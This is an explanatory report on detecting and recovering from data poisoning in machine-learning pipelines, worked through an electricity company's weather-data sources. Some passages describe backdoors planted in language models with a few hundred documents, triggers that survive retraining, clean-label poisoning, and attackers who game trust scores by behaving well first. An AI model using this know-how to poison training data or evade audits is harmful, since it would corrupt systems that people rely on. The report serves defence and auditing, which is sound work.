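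A source's association with other sources is weaker evidence of its reliability than its agreement with them. Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* that people tend to share news websites of similar reliability in the same Telegram chats. Their best model used this pattern and the articles' text to sort websites into three reliability classes. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 55% without the sharing pattern and 36% for random guessing, and it missed 70 of 171 unreliable sites. A low rating from such a model could justify reviewing a source earlier, but not dropping it.

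### Whether scores track harm

A trust score is useful only if low scores correspond to bad outcomes. The clearest reported result comes from a 2022 experiment by Byabazaire and colleagues, described in a review by Gopinath and colleagues. Byabazaire's team calculated a trust score for shared sensor data from measures of data quality, then added noise to the data. Lower scores corresponded to larger prediction errors, with a correlation of −0.95, where −1 is a perfect negative linear relationship.

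The reviewers caution that the score consists of quality measures, so the experiment shows only that it tracked model error under those conditions. It doesn't show that the score causes or measures trustworthiness more broadly. Added noise is also an easy case because it changes the values used to calculate the score. A backdoor from 250 documents would barely change either the score or the ordinary prediction error.

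The same review covers two scores. One, for food supply records, drops when a record fails a comparison across systems, but nobody had validated its formula from end to end. The other, for power companies, used thresholds that had not been calibrated on real data.

An industrial trial is harder to interpret. Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025), in *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, gave batches of pressure readings at a Swedish steel plant quality scores from 0 to 100. They conclude that better data went with better predictions. But in one setting they report a correlation of 0.82 between quality and prediction error, and 0.76 between quality and goodness of fit. Taken literally, the first figure means that better data went with larger errors. Some of their component measures count faults, such as the share of missing values, so they may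 have dropped a minus sign.

### The attacker who behaves well first

Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and by making honest sales. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

Without forgetting, a new source needs only eight good audits to raise its score from 0.5 to 0.9, and with f = 0.9 it needs 16. Someone who buys a lapsed domain or steals a maintainer's password needs none, because he inherits the previous owner's score. Jøsang and Ismail assume that nobody can change identity and leave that problem unsolved. The company should therefore tie the score to the owner and signing key in its register, and reset the score if either changes.

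A source with a bad record can also return under a new name and start at 0.5. The company can make this less attractive by starting newcomers lower. For example, the formula (r + 1)/(r + s + 10) starts them at 0.1, but an honest newcomer then needs 80 good audits instead of eight to reach 0.9.

An attacker may also do a steady amount of damage while keeping its score just above the threshold. Hazard and Singh (2009) proposed measuring reputation systems by how they respond to participants like this, who act strategically to maximise their own gain. With f = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8, a source can fail 14% of its audits and still average 0.8. If the audits catch only half of the bad deliveries, it can corrupt 28% of its files. Counting each bad result five times cuts these figures to about 3% and 7%.

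Capping each source's influence limits the damage even when its trust score is wrong. Suppose the company averages temperatures over a region and weights the stations by score. If one highly trusted station has half the weight and reads ten degrees too high, the average rises by five degrees. If no station can have more than 5% of the weight, the average rises by at most half a degree. The cap has to apply to each owner's combined weight, because an attacker could otherwise get around it by registering ten names. A cap does little against backdoors, since the 250 documents used to plant one would fit under almost any cap.

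The company also needs to audit some files at random, whatever the source's score. If it picks at least one file in 50, it audits an hourly feed about every two days. If the chance of auditing a file were instead 1 minus the score, then without forgetting, a source with 2,000 good results would face an audit only once in about 2,000 files, or every 83 days for an hourly feed. The attacker could then avoid most audits by behaving well at first. Sources with high scores should also still go through signature checks and the review before retraining.

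### Plain pass-or-fail rules

Instead of keeping a score, the company could admit a file only if it passes every required check. An attacker then couldn't use a record of good files to get a bad one admitted. Some failures also shouldn't be averaged with past results, because even two hundred valid signatures don't make up for an invalid one.

Rules are also easier to explain than scores. If a score falls from 0.92 to 0.83, an engineer has to look up the individual checks to find out whether the file was forged or the temperatures were slightly off. A company that admits only data above a threshold score is still using a pass-or-fail rule, but the reason for each refusal is less obvious.

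The main argument for scores is that strict rules throw away useful data. At the steel plant, Bayram and colleagues trained models to predict the lowest pressure in a vacuum chamber, using only data above a chosen quality score. A threshold of 25 out of 100 gave the best predictions, while a threshold of 90 removed about 47% of the data and made predictions clearly worse. This result supports lenient thresholds for ordinary faults, but it comes from one plant where apparently nobody was attacking the sensors.

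In *Towards trust-based data weighting in machine learning*, Murphy, Roedig and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether to discard less trusted data or give it less weight. They marked between 10% and 90% of the rows in two public datasets as less trusted and altered some or all of the marked rows. They then trained models by treating all rows alike, by discarding the marked rows, or by giving the marked rows a trust score of 1 and the rest a score of 10. Weighting generally gave the best predictions, but when few rows were marked, discarding them made predictions only slightly worse, if at all.

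The set-up favoured weighting rows over discarding them. In the housing data, each marked row had only a 50% chance of being altered, so discarding the marked rows removed about as many sound rows as false ones. The researchers also knew in advance which rows to mark. In practice, trust scores can be wrong, and an attacker with a good score would get the higher weight.

Weighting gave mixed results against planted false documents in the medical search system. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers to 0.30 for AI-generated text. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of planted false documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and on two of the ten questions it rose. The researchers note that an attacker who falsely labeled a document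 would escape the penalty entirely.

Some signals that RAND lists for scoring documents have a similar weakness. Citation counts and institutional affiliation describe a source's standing, and a respected website keeps both after someone breaks into it.

Rules seem better than scores wherever a check has a definite answer, such as who signed a file, whether its hash matches and whether the approval covers the task. Scores are more useful for sources that have passed those checks and differ only in how reliable they are, such as two weather stations, one of which is usually off by half a degree. Scores are also a sensible way to decide which sources to audit more often than the minimum, since a mistake there wastes some staff time but doesn't let any file skip a check.

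## Responding when a source fails

Scores and pass-or-fail rules keep doubtful files out as they arrive. When an alarm suggests that the source itself has gone bad, the company also has to deal with files it accepted weeks ago. Its engineers probably won't know the cause yet, so they should begin with steps that are quick and easy to reverse:

1. Quarantine new data from the source.
2. Preserve the evidence.
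3. Switch to a fallback.
4. Estimate when the trouble started.
5. Find every dataset and model that used data from the exposure window.
6. Repair the models.
7. Notify the people affected.
8. Decide whether to re-admit the source.

The order is flexible. People who act on the live forecasts need a warning as soon as the fallback starts, even if the full notice has to wait.

### The first hour

*Quarantine* means keeping new data from a source out of training and live use until someone has examined it. The company keeps receiving the files, because refusing them would hide what the source is now sending and leave a gap in the data if the alarm turns out to be false. It also stops any training run that reads from the source, including scheduled runs.

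The NSA and its partners advise against storing suspicious data and tell downloaders to discard anything that fails its hash check. This makes sense for the training database, but if engineers delete the only copy of a bad file, they can't find out what was wrong with it or when the problem began. They can keep a copy in a separate store that the training software cannot read, along with the delivery logs, the monitoring charts and the models in use at the time. They should also save the source's domain registration details the same day, because these records usually show only the current owner.

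For training, the fallback is the last snapshot known to be good. Yesterday's snapshot is unlikely to qualify, because the source had probably been supplying bad data for some time before the alarm. When reviews took place every 90 days and each had a 50% chance of catching a compromise, detection took 135 days on average, so a company that deletes snapshots after three months will often have no clean one left.

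A snapshot can't supply tonight's temperatures, so the live forecast needs a different fallback. If the problem affects only the smaller operator's 300 stations, the company can use the other 1,700. If it affects the whole weather firm, the company may have to rely on its own thermometers and seasonal averages. Besides rejection and fallback, Gopinath and colleagues list milder responses, including monitoring the data and restricting its use. For example, the company might keep the readings for regional forecasts but stop using them for frost warnings.

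### Dating the start

Suppose a CUSUM chart compares the 300 stations each day with neighbouring ones under different ownership, and it raises an alarm on 18 June. The sum falls back to zero while readings look normal, so a simple estimate of when the fault began is the day after the last zero. The last zero was on 7 June, which puts the estimated start at 8 June.

This estimate can be too early. In the earlier 15-measurement CUSUM example, the sum was already nonzero by the sixth measurement, but the real shift came at the eighth.

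A late estimate does more harm because it leaves bad data in use. A faulty station can still have a few normal-looking days, which may bring the sum back to zero. Suppose the fault shifts readings by one standard deviation, the allowance k is 0.5, and the sum is at zero when the fault begins. If the daily scores are independent and normally distributed, the sum has about a 47% chance of returning to zero at least once afterwards. In about 5% of cases, the estimate is more than eight days late. Slow poisoning is even harder to date because its first small shifts may hardly move the sum.

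The engineers should therefore compare the estimate with other records:

| Record | What it shows | Likely start |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM chart | The sum last stood at zero on 7 June | 8 June |
| Hash log | The operator's station list matched its stored hash on 1 June but not on 2 June, and an engineer accepted the new list as a routine correction | 1 or 2 June |
| Domain registration | The operator's domain got a new owner on 29 May | 29 May or later |
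| Last independent check | An inspector with a calibrated thermometer found nothing wrong on 12 May | After 12 May |

None of these records can establish on its own when the source failed. The hash log covers only the station list. The ownership record would show a change of owner, but a new owner may wait weeks before altering anything, and the record would not show a break-in on the operator's server.

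The safest choice is to start the window on 13 May, the day after the last outside evidence that the stations were sound. Starting then, 26 days before the CUSUM estimate, adds about 187,000 readings to the window, or roughly 1% of a year's readings from all 2,000 stations. Losing them would probably make little difference to the forecast, but a window that is too short could leave poisoned readings in the next training set and force the company to repeat the repair. Even 13 May may be too late if the inspector visited only some of the stations.

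### From a date to the affected models

The engineers now have a source and a date. They start a list with the 888 hourly files that arrived from 13 May to the end of 18 June. They add everything made from an item on the list, then repeat the search until it finds nothing new. The company's lineage records might give this result:

| Item | Date | Made from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training snapshot A | 1 May | Readings up to 30 April | Clear |
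| Demand model 14 | 2 May | Snapshot A | Model clear, but its forecasts from 13 May used suspect readings |
| Training snapshot B | 1 June | Readings up to 31 May | Affected |
| Demand model 15 | 2 June | Snapshot B | Affected |
| Frost dataset | 5 June | Another team's copy of snapshot B | Affected |
| Frost model | 6 June | Frost dataset | Affected |
| Second version of the baseline | 10 June | Recent readings | Affected |
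| Power-purchase model | 12 June | Prices and forecasts from demand model 15 | Affected |

The power-purchase model is the easiest to miss because it was trained on another model's forecasts, and its training data contains no temperatures. To catch such cases, the NSA and its partners advise tracking the training data behind each line of models.

The frost dataset would also be missing from the list if the other team had copied the snapshot without recording it. The company should treat any dataset without a lineage record as affected until someone shows otherwise. The engineers also need to go back to the first version of the baseline before using it to judge whether a repair has worked.

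Holding new readings for a month before adding them to the training set would have made this list much shorter. Snapshot B would then have ended around 1 May, and neither it nor the frost model would be affected. The second baseline and the power-purchase model would still be affected, since demand model 15 would have made its forecasts from suspect live readings.

### Repairing the models

The quickest repair is to roll back to demand model 14. AWS recommends keeping versioned copies of training data and models so that engineers can return to a known good version. This works regardless of what the poisoned data was designed to do, because model 14 never trained on the suspect readings. Rollback doesn't protect the model from bad live inputs, so the feed has to stay in quarantine. The company also loses whatever later versions learned, which is only a month's data here but could have been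 a year's if the compromise had lasted longer.

Retraining without the suspect data keeps what the company has since learned from other sources. This may take one night for a demand forecast, but it can be expensive for a language model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, that comes to about 2 × 10²² operations, or 14,000 hours on a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. If renting the processor costs $2.50 an hour, one retraining costs about $35,000. The largest commercial models need more than a thousand times as much computing.

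Retraining also fails if some of the poison is still in the data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that unidentified poisoned examples will plant the same trigger in the new model. This is another reason to drop everything the source sent during a wide window, not only the records that look wrong.

#### Unlearning

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model to remove the influence of particular data without retraining it from scratch. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained without that data. Researchers first developed unlearning mainly for privacy, where a person asks a company to forget their records and the company knows exactly which records to remove. But after a poisoning attack, the company may have found only some of the bad data.

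Unlearning may fail even when the owner has identified all the poisoned images. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers under this condition. In some tests the attacker had given images false labels, and in others the attacker had also added a small trigger pattern. How well the methods worked varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. For example, a method called PGU preserved the model's accuracy when 2,500 images were falsely labelled, but not when 5,000 were.

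Schoepf and Foster studied the harder case where the owner has found only part of the poisoned data. They adapted an existing method, SSD, which weakens parameters that matter much more to the unwanted data than to the rest. Their version is less sensitive to outliers and reduced the average loss of accuracy caused by unlearning from 5.68% to 1.41%. The owner still has to test separately whether the backdoor is gone.

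*Delta-Influence* tries to find poisoned examples with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. One attack it covers, Witches' Brew, leaves every label correct, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

Unlearning also helped in the hydraulic simulation mentioned earlier, which Gopinath and colleagues attribute to Kabashkin. The simulation used federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model by sending updates instead of raw data. Drift in a faulty sensor had cut recall from 91.1% to 78.3%, and unlearning the faulty contributions recovered much of the loss.

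A backdoor is harder to remove than damage from drift. Engineers can watch recall recover as they repair the damage from drift, but ordinary tests may miss a backdoor both before and after the repair. Further training on reliable readings also corrects drift, but it does little to remove a backdoor because clean data probably never contains the trigger.

A company that can afford to retrain has little reason to rely on unlearning. Unlearning is more useful for a very large model with no clean earlier version, where it can serve as a stopgap until the next full training run.

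### Notifying people, and the Mercor breach

The first notice should go to the people who act on the model's output and to teams that copied the data. It should give the dates, the models affected and what to use instead. Few studies have examined how to word such a warning. Only one of the 27 studies that Gopinath and colleagues reviewed reported telling an operator in ordinary language that an input was unfamiliar, and none tested what operators did with information about data quality.

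A breach at Mercor in March 2026 shows how customers respond when a data supplier fails. Mercor hires experts such as doctors and lawyers to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

The attack reached Mercor through its use of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. According to TechInformed, attackers took over a LiteLLM maintainer's account and published two malicious versions of the library on 24 March. LiteLLM's developers thought the attack had probably started with Trivy, a security scanner in their release process. An AI developer that bought data from Mercor was therefore exposed to a break-in at least two suppliers behind Mercor.

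Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), relying partly on Wired, reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reported that Meta later ended the relationship as part of a security review.

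Mercor (2026) said the effect on customer information was very limited, because many customers work on their own platforms, and that it had shared specific findings with each of them. It also claimed that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" in recent months, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor wasn't counting Meta.

In its notice, Mercor describes stolen data but does not mention altered data. Customers reportedly worried mainly that competitors might learn their training methods. The case therefore shows how customers suspend and re-examine a supplier, but it isn't evidence of poisoning. To rule out tampering, customers would still have had to compare Mercor's deliveries with hashes or copies stored before the breach.

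Relying on a single report for dates can also leave part of an exposure unchecked. The Next Web dated the malicious LiteLLM releases to 27 March, and a customer who started its exposure window then would have missed three of the seven days on which the intruder had access. Ending the window when the releases were removed would also have been too early. They were online for hours at most, but they collected passwords and keys, and the intruder stayed in Mercor's systems for days. Mercor first emailed its experts in early April and sent the completed findings on 25 June, so customers had to make their first decisions with incomplete information.

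### Cutting off a sound source

Quarantining a sound source makes the forecast worse for no benefit. Let q be the chance that the source is compromised, A the daily loss from using it if it is, and B the daily cost of doing without it. Quarantine is worthwhile when

qA > B, or q > B/A

Suppose a compromise costs $2 million a year, or about $5,500 a day. If doing without the smaller operator's 300 stations costs $200 a day, the company should quarantine them once q exceeds about 4%. If doing without all 2,000 stations costs $4,000 a day, it should quarantine the whole feed only if q exceeds about 73%. In the earlier example, the chance of an attack was about 14% after a sudden change that the weather firm could not explain. That justifies quarantining the 300 stations but not the whole feed.

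An average daily cost can hide an important loss. If the 300 stations include all those in the mountains, the company may do well without them on most days but badly on the coldest nights. Quarantining the readings rather than refusing them at least lets the company add them to the training set later if they prove sound.

Automatic quarantine needs a high alarm threshold. At the usual setting, the company's 1,000 pairs of CUSUM charts gave about 2.2 false alarms a day. If each false alarm put a different source in quarantine for three days, six or seven of the company's 100 sources would be quarantined unnecessarily at any time.

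Someone could also set off alarms on purpose. A rival of the weather firm might warm a few thermometers or send forged files in the firm's name, hoping the company will drop the firm. An attacker who controls the fallback source has an even better reason to do this. The company should not count a file with an invalid signature against the firm, since anyone could have sent it. The company should also choose a fallback under different ownership and require a person's approval before software cuts off several sources in one day.

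Research on deliberately provoked false alarms is hard to find. The nearest work concerns attacks on the repair itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes attackers who contribute specially chosen data and later ask for its removal, which makes some unlearning methods much slower. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) also covers attackers who use removal requests to make a model forget more than it should. One defence is to check that the data named in a request was in the training set.

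### Letting a source back in

LiteLLM is an example of re-admission in software. SANS, a security training organisation, reported that LiteLLM's developer, BerriAI, stopped publishing new versions on 25 March and resumed only after a forensic audit led by the security firm Mandiant. An outside audit gives users better grounds for confidence than the developer's word alone.

The electricity company could ask the weather firm for the same, along with an explanation of how the fault or break-in happened. After a break-in, the firm also has to replace its passwords and signing keys, because an intruder who copied them can return after the firm has cleaned its computers. The electricity company then repeats the checks it used when it first approved the source.

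Before using the readings again, the company can receive and audit them for a trial period. As with the known-answer records, if 5% of deliveries are still bad, 59 audits have a 95% chance of catching at least one, provided no audit misses a bad delivery. At one audit a day, this takes about two months. A patient intruder can send good data for that long, however, so the company still needs to find out how the intruder got in, even if the trial finds nothing wrong.

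The weather firm may offer corrected readings for the exposure window. These need their own checks, and the company should store them as a new version without overwriting the originals. NSA and its partners give similar advice about any lasting change to stored data.

If nobody can find the cause, a limited approval may be reasonable. The company could use the stations' readings for live forecasts whenever they match those of neighbouring stations, but keep them out of the training data, where a bad reading does more lasting harm.

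## Testing and auditing the checks

A manager, an insurer or a large customer may have to judge whether the electricity company re-checks its sources. A written policy and a tidy source register are weak evidence, because both can exist without anyone examining a file. An auditor learns more from decisions in which the company gave something up, and from tests whose timing and content the engineers didn't know in advance.

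### Records to ask for

The auditor should choose which sources to examine, since engineers will naturally offer their best examples.

| Record | What it should contain | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Re-validation decisions | Date, reviewer, evidence from outside the source, and the decision to keep, limit or withdraw approval | Fifty renewals signed within an hour |
| Alarms and their outcomes | Time of the alarm, who investigated, what they found and what they did | "Normal variation" on every line, with no chart or comparison attached |
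| Sources downgraded or removed | The reason, the date, and proof that the data stopped reaching models | Later training sets that still include the source |
| Overdue reviews | The original due date, the current one, and the possible loss | Nothing overdue, because someone keeps moving the dates |

A simple count of overdue reviews can mislead. With the figures used earlier to set review intervals, the weather feed's expected loss is 50 times the holiday calendar's, so one overdue weather review may matter more than dozens of overdue calendar reviews.

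The auditor should also trace some data in both directions between the register and the models. Following a source from the register to the latest model shows whether its entry is up to date. To find a source that nobody registered, such as the training snapshot the frost team copied, the auditor has to start from a model's training data and look for each source in the register.

To test expiry, the auditor can look for approvals that lapsed and check the delivery log for the days that followed. If files from those sources kept entering the training set, the pipeline is not enforcing expiry. If no approval has ever lapsed, the company can deliberately let one lapse for a source it can spare, such as the volunteer event listings.

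### Programmes that look complete

Suppose the company reviews 200 sources every quarter for two years, and all 1,600 reviews end in renewal. This is suspicious but doesn't prove that the reviews are missing compromises. If each source is compromised once every 20 years on average, there should have been about 20 compromises in that time, and even mediocre reviews would have found some. If the true rate is a tenth of that, the expected number is only about two, and there is a 14% chance that none occurred.

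Honest changes are a better test because they are much more common. If each source changes a sensor, a column or a definition once a year, reviewers should have found about 400 such changes and recorded a note, a conversion or a new baseline for each. If the company has 1,600 renewals on file and no record of any change, its reviewers almost certainly aren't looking at the data.

Unread alarms are harder to spot. Naveed and colleagues found that software handles most detection and alerting, while people still do much of the set-up and investigation. The detection log will therefore look the same if engineers stop investigating. Of their 94 sources, 15 reported trouble with alert quality or thresholds, which can lead engineers to ignore alarms, and 30 reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills.

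Real investigations take time and leave traces. The company's 1,000 pairs of CUSUM charts produced about 15 false alarms a week. Investigating them at 20 minutes each would take five hours a week, and the auditor should be able to find some of the phone calls, database queries and saved charts. The auditor can also reopen 20 closed alarms and repeat the investigations.

Large activity figures are no substitute for testing whether checks catch faults. Naveed and colleagues cite Superwise, a monitoring company that reports having monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, and Coralogix, another that claims more than 4,000 teams as users. Neither figure measures how many faults the product caught. Likewise, a company's 98% on-time completion rate for reviews doesn't measure how many faults those reviews caught.

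### Drills with altered data

In a drill, someone inserts altered data into a feed and waits to see whether anyone notices. Researchers who compare drift detectors do something similar when they add artificial changes to stored datasets, but a drill can also test the people who receive the alarms. One way to run it is:

1. A drill leader from outside the team on duty picks a source, an alteration and a random start time. The leader writes these on a sealed list, with a hash of every altered file.
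2. The leader inserts the files where the company receives the feed. Altering a signed file breaks its signature, so a drill of the later checks has to start after the signature check.
3. The altered files go through the usual checks and can set off the usual alarms. After the last check, a switch puts the original files back before any forecast or training run can use the altered ones.
4. The drill ends when someone takes the right action, or after 30 days. The leader steps in sooner if the engineers are about to cut off the feed or accuse the supplier.
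5. The leader uses the hashes to search every dataset and baseline for leftovers. An altered file that stays in the training data is no longer harmless.

Published results of such drills on data feeds are hard to find. With invented figures, 20 insertions might give:

| Alteration | Insertions | Alarms | Right actions | Average delay before the action | Altered records accepted meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
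| All stations in Fahrenheit | 5 | 5 | 5 | None, stopped at the first file | 0 |
| 300 stations one degree too high | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 days | 43,200 |
| 300 stations rising by 0.1 degrees a day | 5 | 3 | 2 | 16 days | 115,200 |
| Station list that puts 300 stations in the wrong places | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 day | 7,200 |

The software raised an alarm for 17 of the 20 insertions (85%), but the engineers took the right action for only 14 (70%). A better detector would not have helped in two of the cases, because the engineers saw that the station list no longer matched its hash and accepted the change as a routine correction.

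The delays in the table exclude insertions that were never caught, so the checks look faster than they are. Of the five slow rises, the checks caught two after 16 days and had not caught the other three by the 30-day limit. The average delay was therefore at least 24 days, during which the company would have accepted about 176,000 altered records per insertion.

The leader also has to count false alarms per week, meaning alarms that neither a drill nor a real fault caused, because otherwise a system that raises an alarm about everything would get a perfect score. False alarms can also inflate the share of insertions caught. A source with ten pairs of CUSUM charts has a 48% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days even if nothing has changed. An insertion should therefore count as caught only if the engineers identify what someone altered, such as the 300 stations.

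Live drills are slow and take up staff time. The company can also alter last winter's stored files and run them through the same software overnight, hundreds of times if necessary. This tests the detectors well, including against attacks that take months. It doesn't show whether anyone reads the alarms, so the company still needs some live drills.

### What a small drill can show

Suppose the engineers catch all 20 insertions. The true miss rate m could still be well above zero, because checks that miss some alterations will sometimes catch 20 in a row. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect result is given by

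(1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

| Insertions, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

In the invented drill, the engineers missed six of 20, or 30%, but their true miss rate could be as high as 51%. If they catch 17 next quarter instead of 14, that would be weak evidence of improvement, because chance alone would produce a gain of three or more about one time in six.

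If the 20 insertions test scheduled reviews, the result also gives p, the chance that a review catches a compromise. A miss rate of 14% would raise the mean delay under quarterly reviews from 45 days to about 60.

The calculation assumes that each insertion is a separate test. Five switches to Fahrenheit are close to one test repeated five times, because software that catches one will probably catch the rest. The leader should vary the size of the change, the stations and the season.

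A larger problem is that the result applies only to attacks like those the leader inserted. Catching 20 faulty temperature files is no evidence that the company would notice 250 documents that plant a backdoor. The leader can find other attacks to insert in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models such as a demand forecast, its index has separate entries for targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning and clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the labels correct. An auditor can use the index to find attacks that have no drill and ask why.

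The catalogue is not meant to be exhaustive, and it leaves out failures that involve no attacker, so the leader has to add unit changes and ageing sensors from the company's own experience. In June 2025, NIST announced an error on the page where the index begins in Vassilev and colleagues' report. Users should look for a corrected version before copying its codes into their own records.

### Official advice

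The joint guidance that NSA and its partners published in May 2025 is advice. They wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including operators of critical infrastructure such as the electricity company. An auditor can turn its main recommendations into requests for evidence:

| Recommendation | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Track where data came from in a signed log | The entries for one batch, from arrival to training |
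| Curators of web datasets periodically download the material again | The date and results of the last download, and what the curator did about changed items |
| Verify data each time new data or user feedback enters a model | The verification record for the latest retraining |
| Assess data security risks continually | The last two assessments, and what changed between them |

The agencies also say that curators and developers of large models should ideally provide evidence, such as test results, that their filtering works. This is the closest they come to asking for the results of a drill. But they offer the guidance without any warranty and set no review interval or minimum share of attacks to catch, so a company could follow every recommendation and still have checks that miss half of all bad deliveries.

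The NIST catalogue is voluntary too. Vassilev and colleagues state that it creates no legal requirement or defence, so a company can't answer a lawsuit just by showing that it followed NIST. They also decline to recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. The company and the people who rely on it therefore have to decide whether a possible miss rate of 14% is good enough.

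A contract can make some of this advice binding. The electricity company could require the weather firm to announce changes of units or suppliers in advance, keep signed logs and take part in drills.

### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU AI Act is law, but its main requirements on data cover only "high-risk" systems and don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, amended the Act and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Older summaries may give different dates, such as Digital Policy Alert's 2 August 2027 for the second group.

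Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a system. The provider (the company that develops or markets the system) must manage how it collects, labels and cleans the data and address where the data came from. The data must suit the system's purpose and be as free of errors as possible.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, they must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use or performance, for example by manipulating datasets or poisoning models. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret robustness and cybersecurity together as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and they find legal shortcomings in the provisions.

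Neither article specifies how often to re-check a source, what share of attacks the checks must catch or how to test them. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but they are late, which is one reason the EU gives for amending the Act. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the new dates give the standards committee time to publish the standards. Until then, it is unclear what "appropriate" means for a weather feed.

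These articles may not cover the electricity company's forecast. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category is for safety components. Under the 2026 regulation, a safety function means preventing or reducing risks to health and safety, and systems meant only to improve performance or efficiency do not qualify. A forecast used only to buy power would probably fall outside the category, but a model that disconnects overloaded lines to prevent fires might be included.

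A provider can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, but only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. An auditor should check whether the declaration covers poisoned training data or only ordinary software security.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* offers a compliance checklist, with yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has documented error rates and recorded its robustness tests. The checklist is the research institute's own and has no legal force. It is a sensible starting point, but a "yes" shows only that a report exists, so the auditor still has to read the report and find out how many alterations the tests missed.

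### What researchers have left untested

Auditors have little research to help them judge whether a full set of checks works together. Gopinath and colleagues reviewed 27 studies, and none of them covers the whole data life cycle, from setting requirements through collection, preparation and training to live use.

The reviewers searched three databases for English-language, peer-reviewed studies published between January 2020 and February 2026. They found 693 after removing duplicates, and screening left 32 to read in full. They scored each of these on ten criteria, such as whether its evidence supported its claims, and kept the 27 that scored at least six out of ten. Only ten of the 27 scored eight or more, which the reviewers considered high quality.

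Monitoring of live systems was the most common subject, with 11 studies. Only three dealt with the integrity of training data or model updates. The reviewers also found that checks on the origin and handling of data are poorly connected to live monitoring. In the electricity company, one team might record the smaller operator's change of owner while another keeps the same alarm thresholds for that operator's 300 stations. A third team might then retrain the model without hearing about either the new owner or a later alarm. If the checks were connected, a change of owner would automatically lead to closer monitoring and a pause before retraining.

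The cut-off score probably isn't responsible for this finding, because adding back the five rejected studies didn't change the main conclusions. The search is a more likely weakness, since it required terms about trust and about embedded or industrial systems and could have missed relevant work that used other words. One reviewer also selected the studies alone, and they offer little evidence about large language models or AI agents. Some companies may also have connected their checks without publishing the work.

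Naveed and colleagues found a similar gap in a broader search, which included 57 sources from outside academic journals. They divided a machine learning system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the results. No source covered monitoring for all five layers, and only eight covered four. Only two reported a user study, so there is even less evidence about whether people respond correctly to alarms than about whether software raises them.

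The overhead of connecting the checks is also unclear. Gopinath and colleagues found that studies rarely measure memory, energy or communication overhead, and only one industrial study reports the delay through the whole process. A company that wants to check each hourly file before using it would have to measure that delay on its own system.
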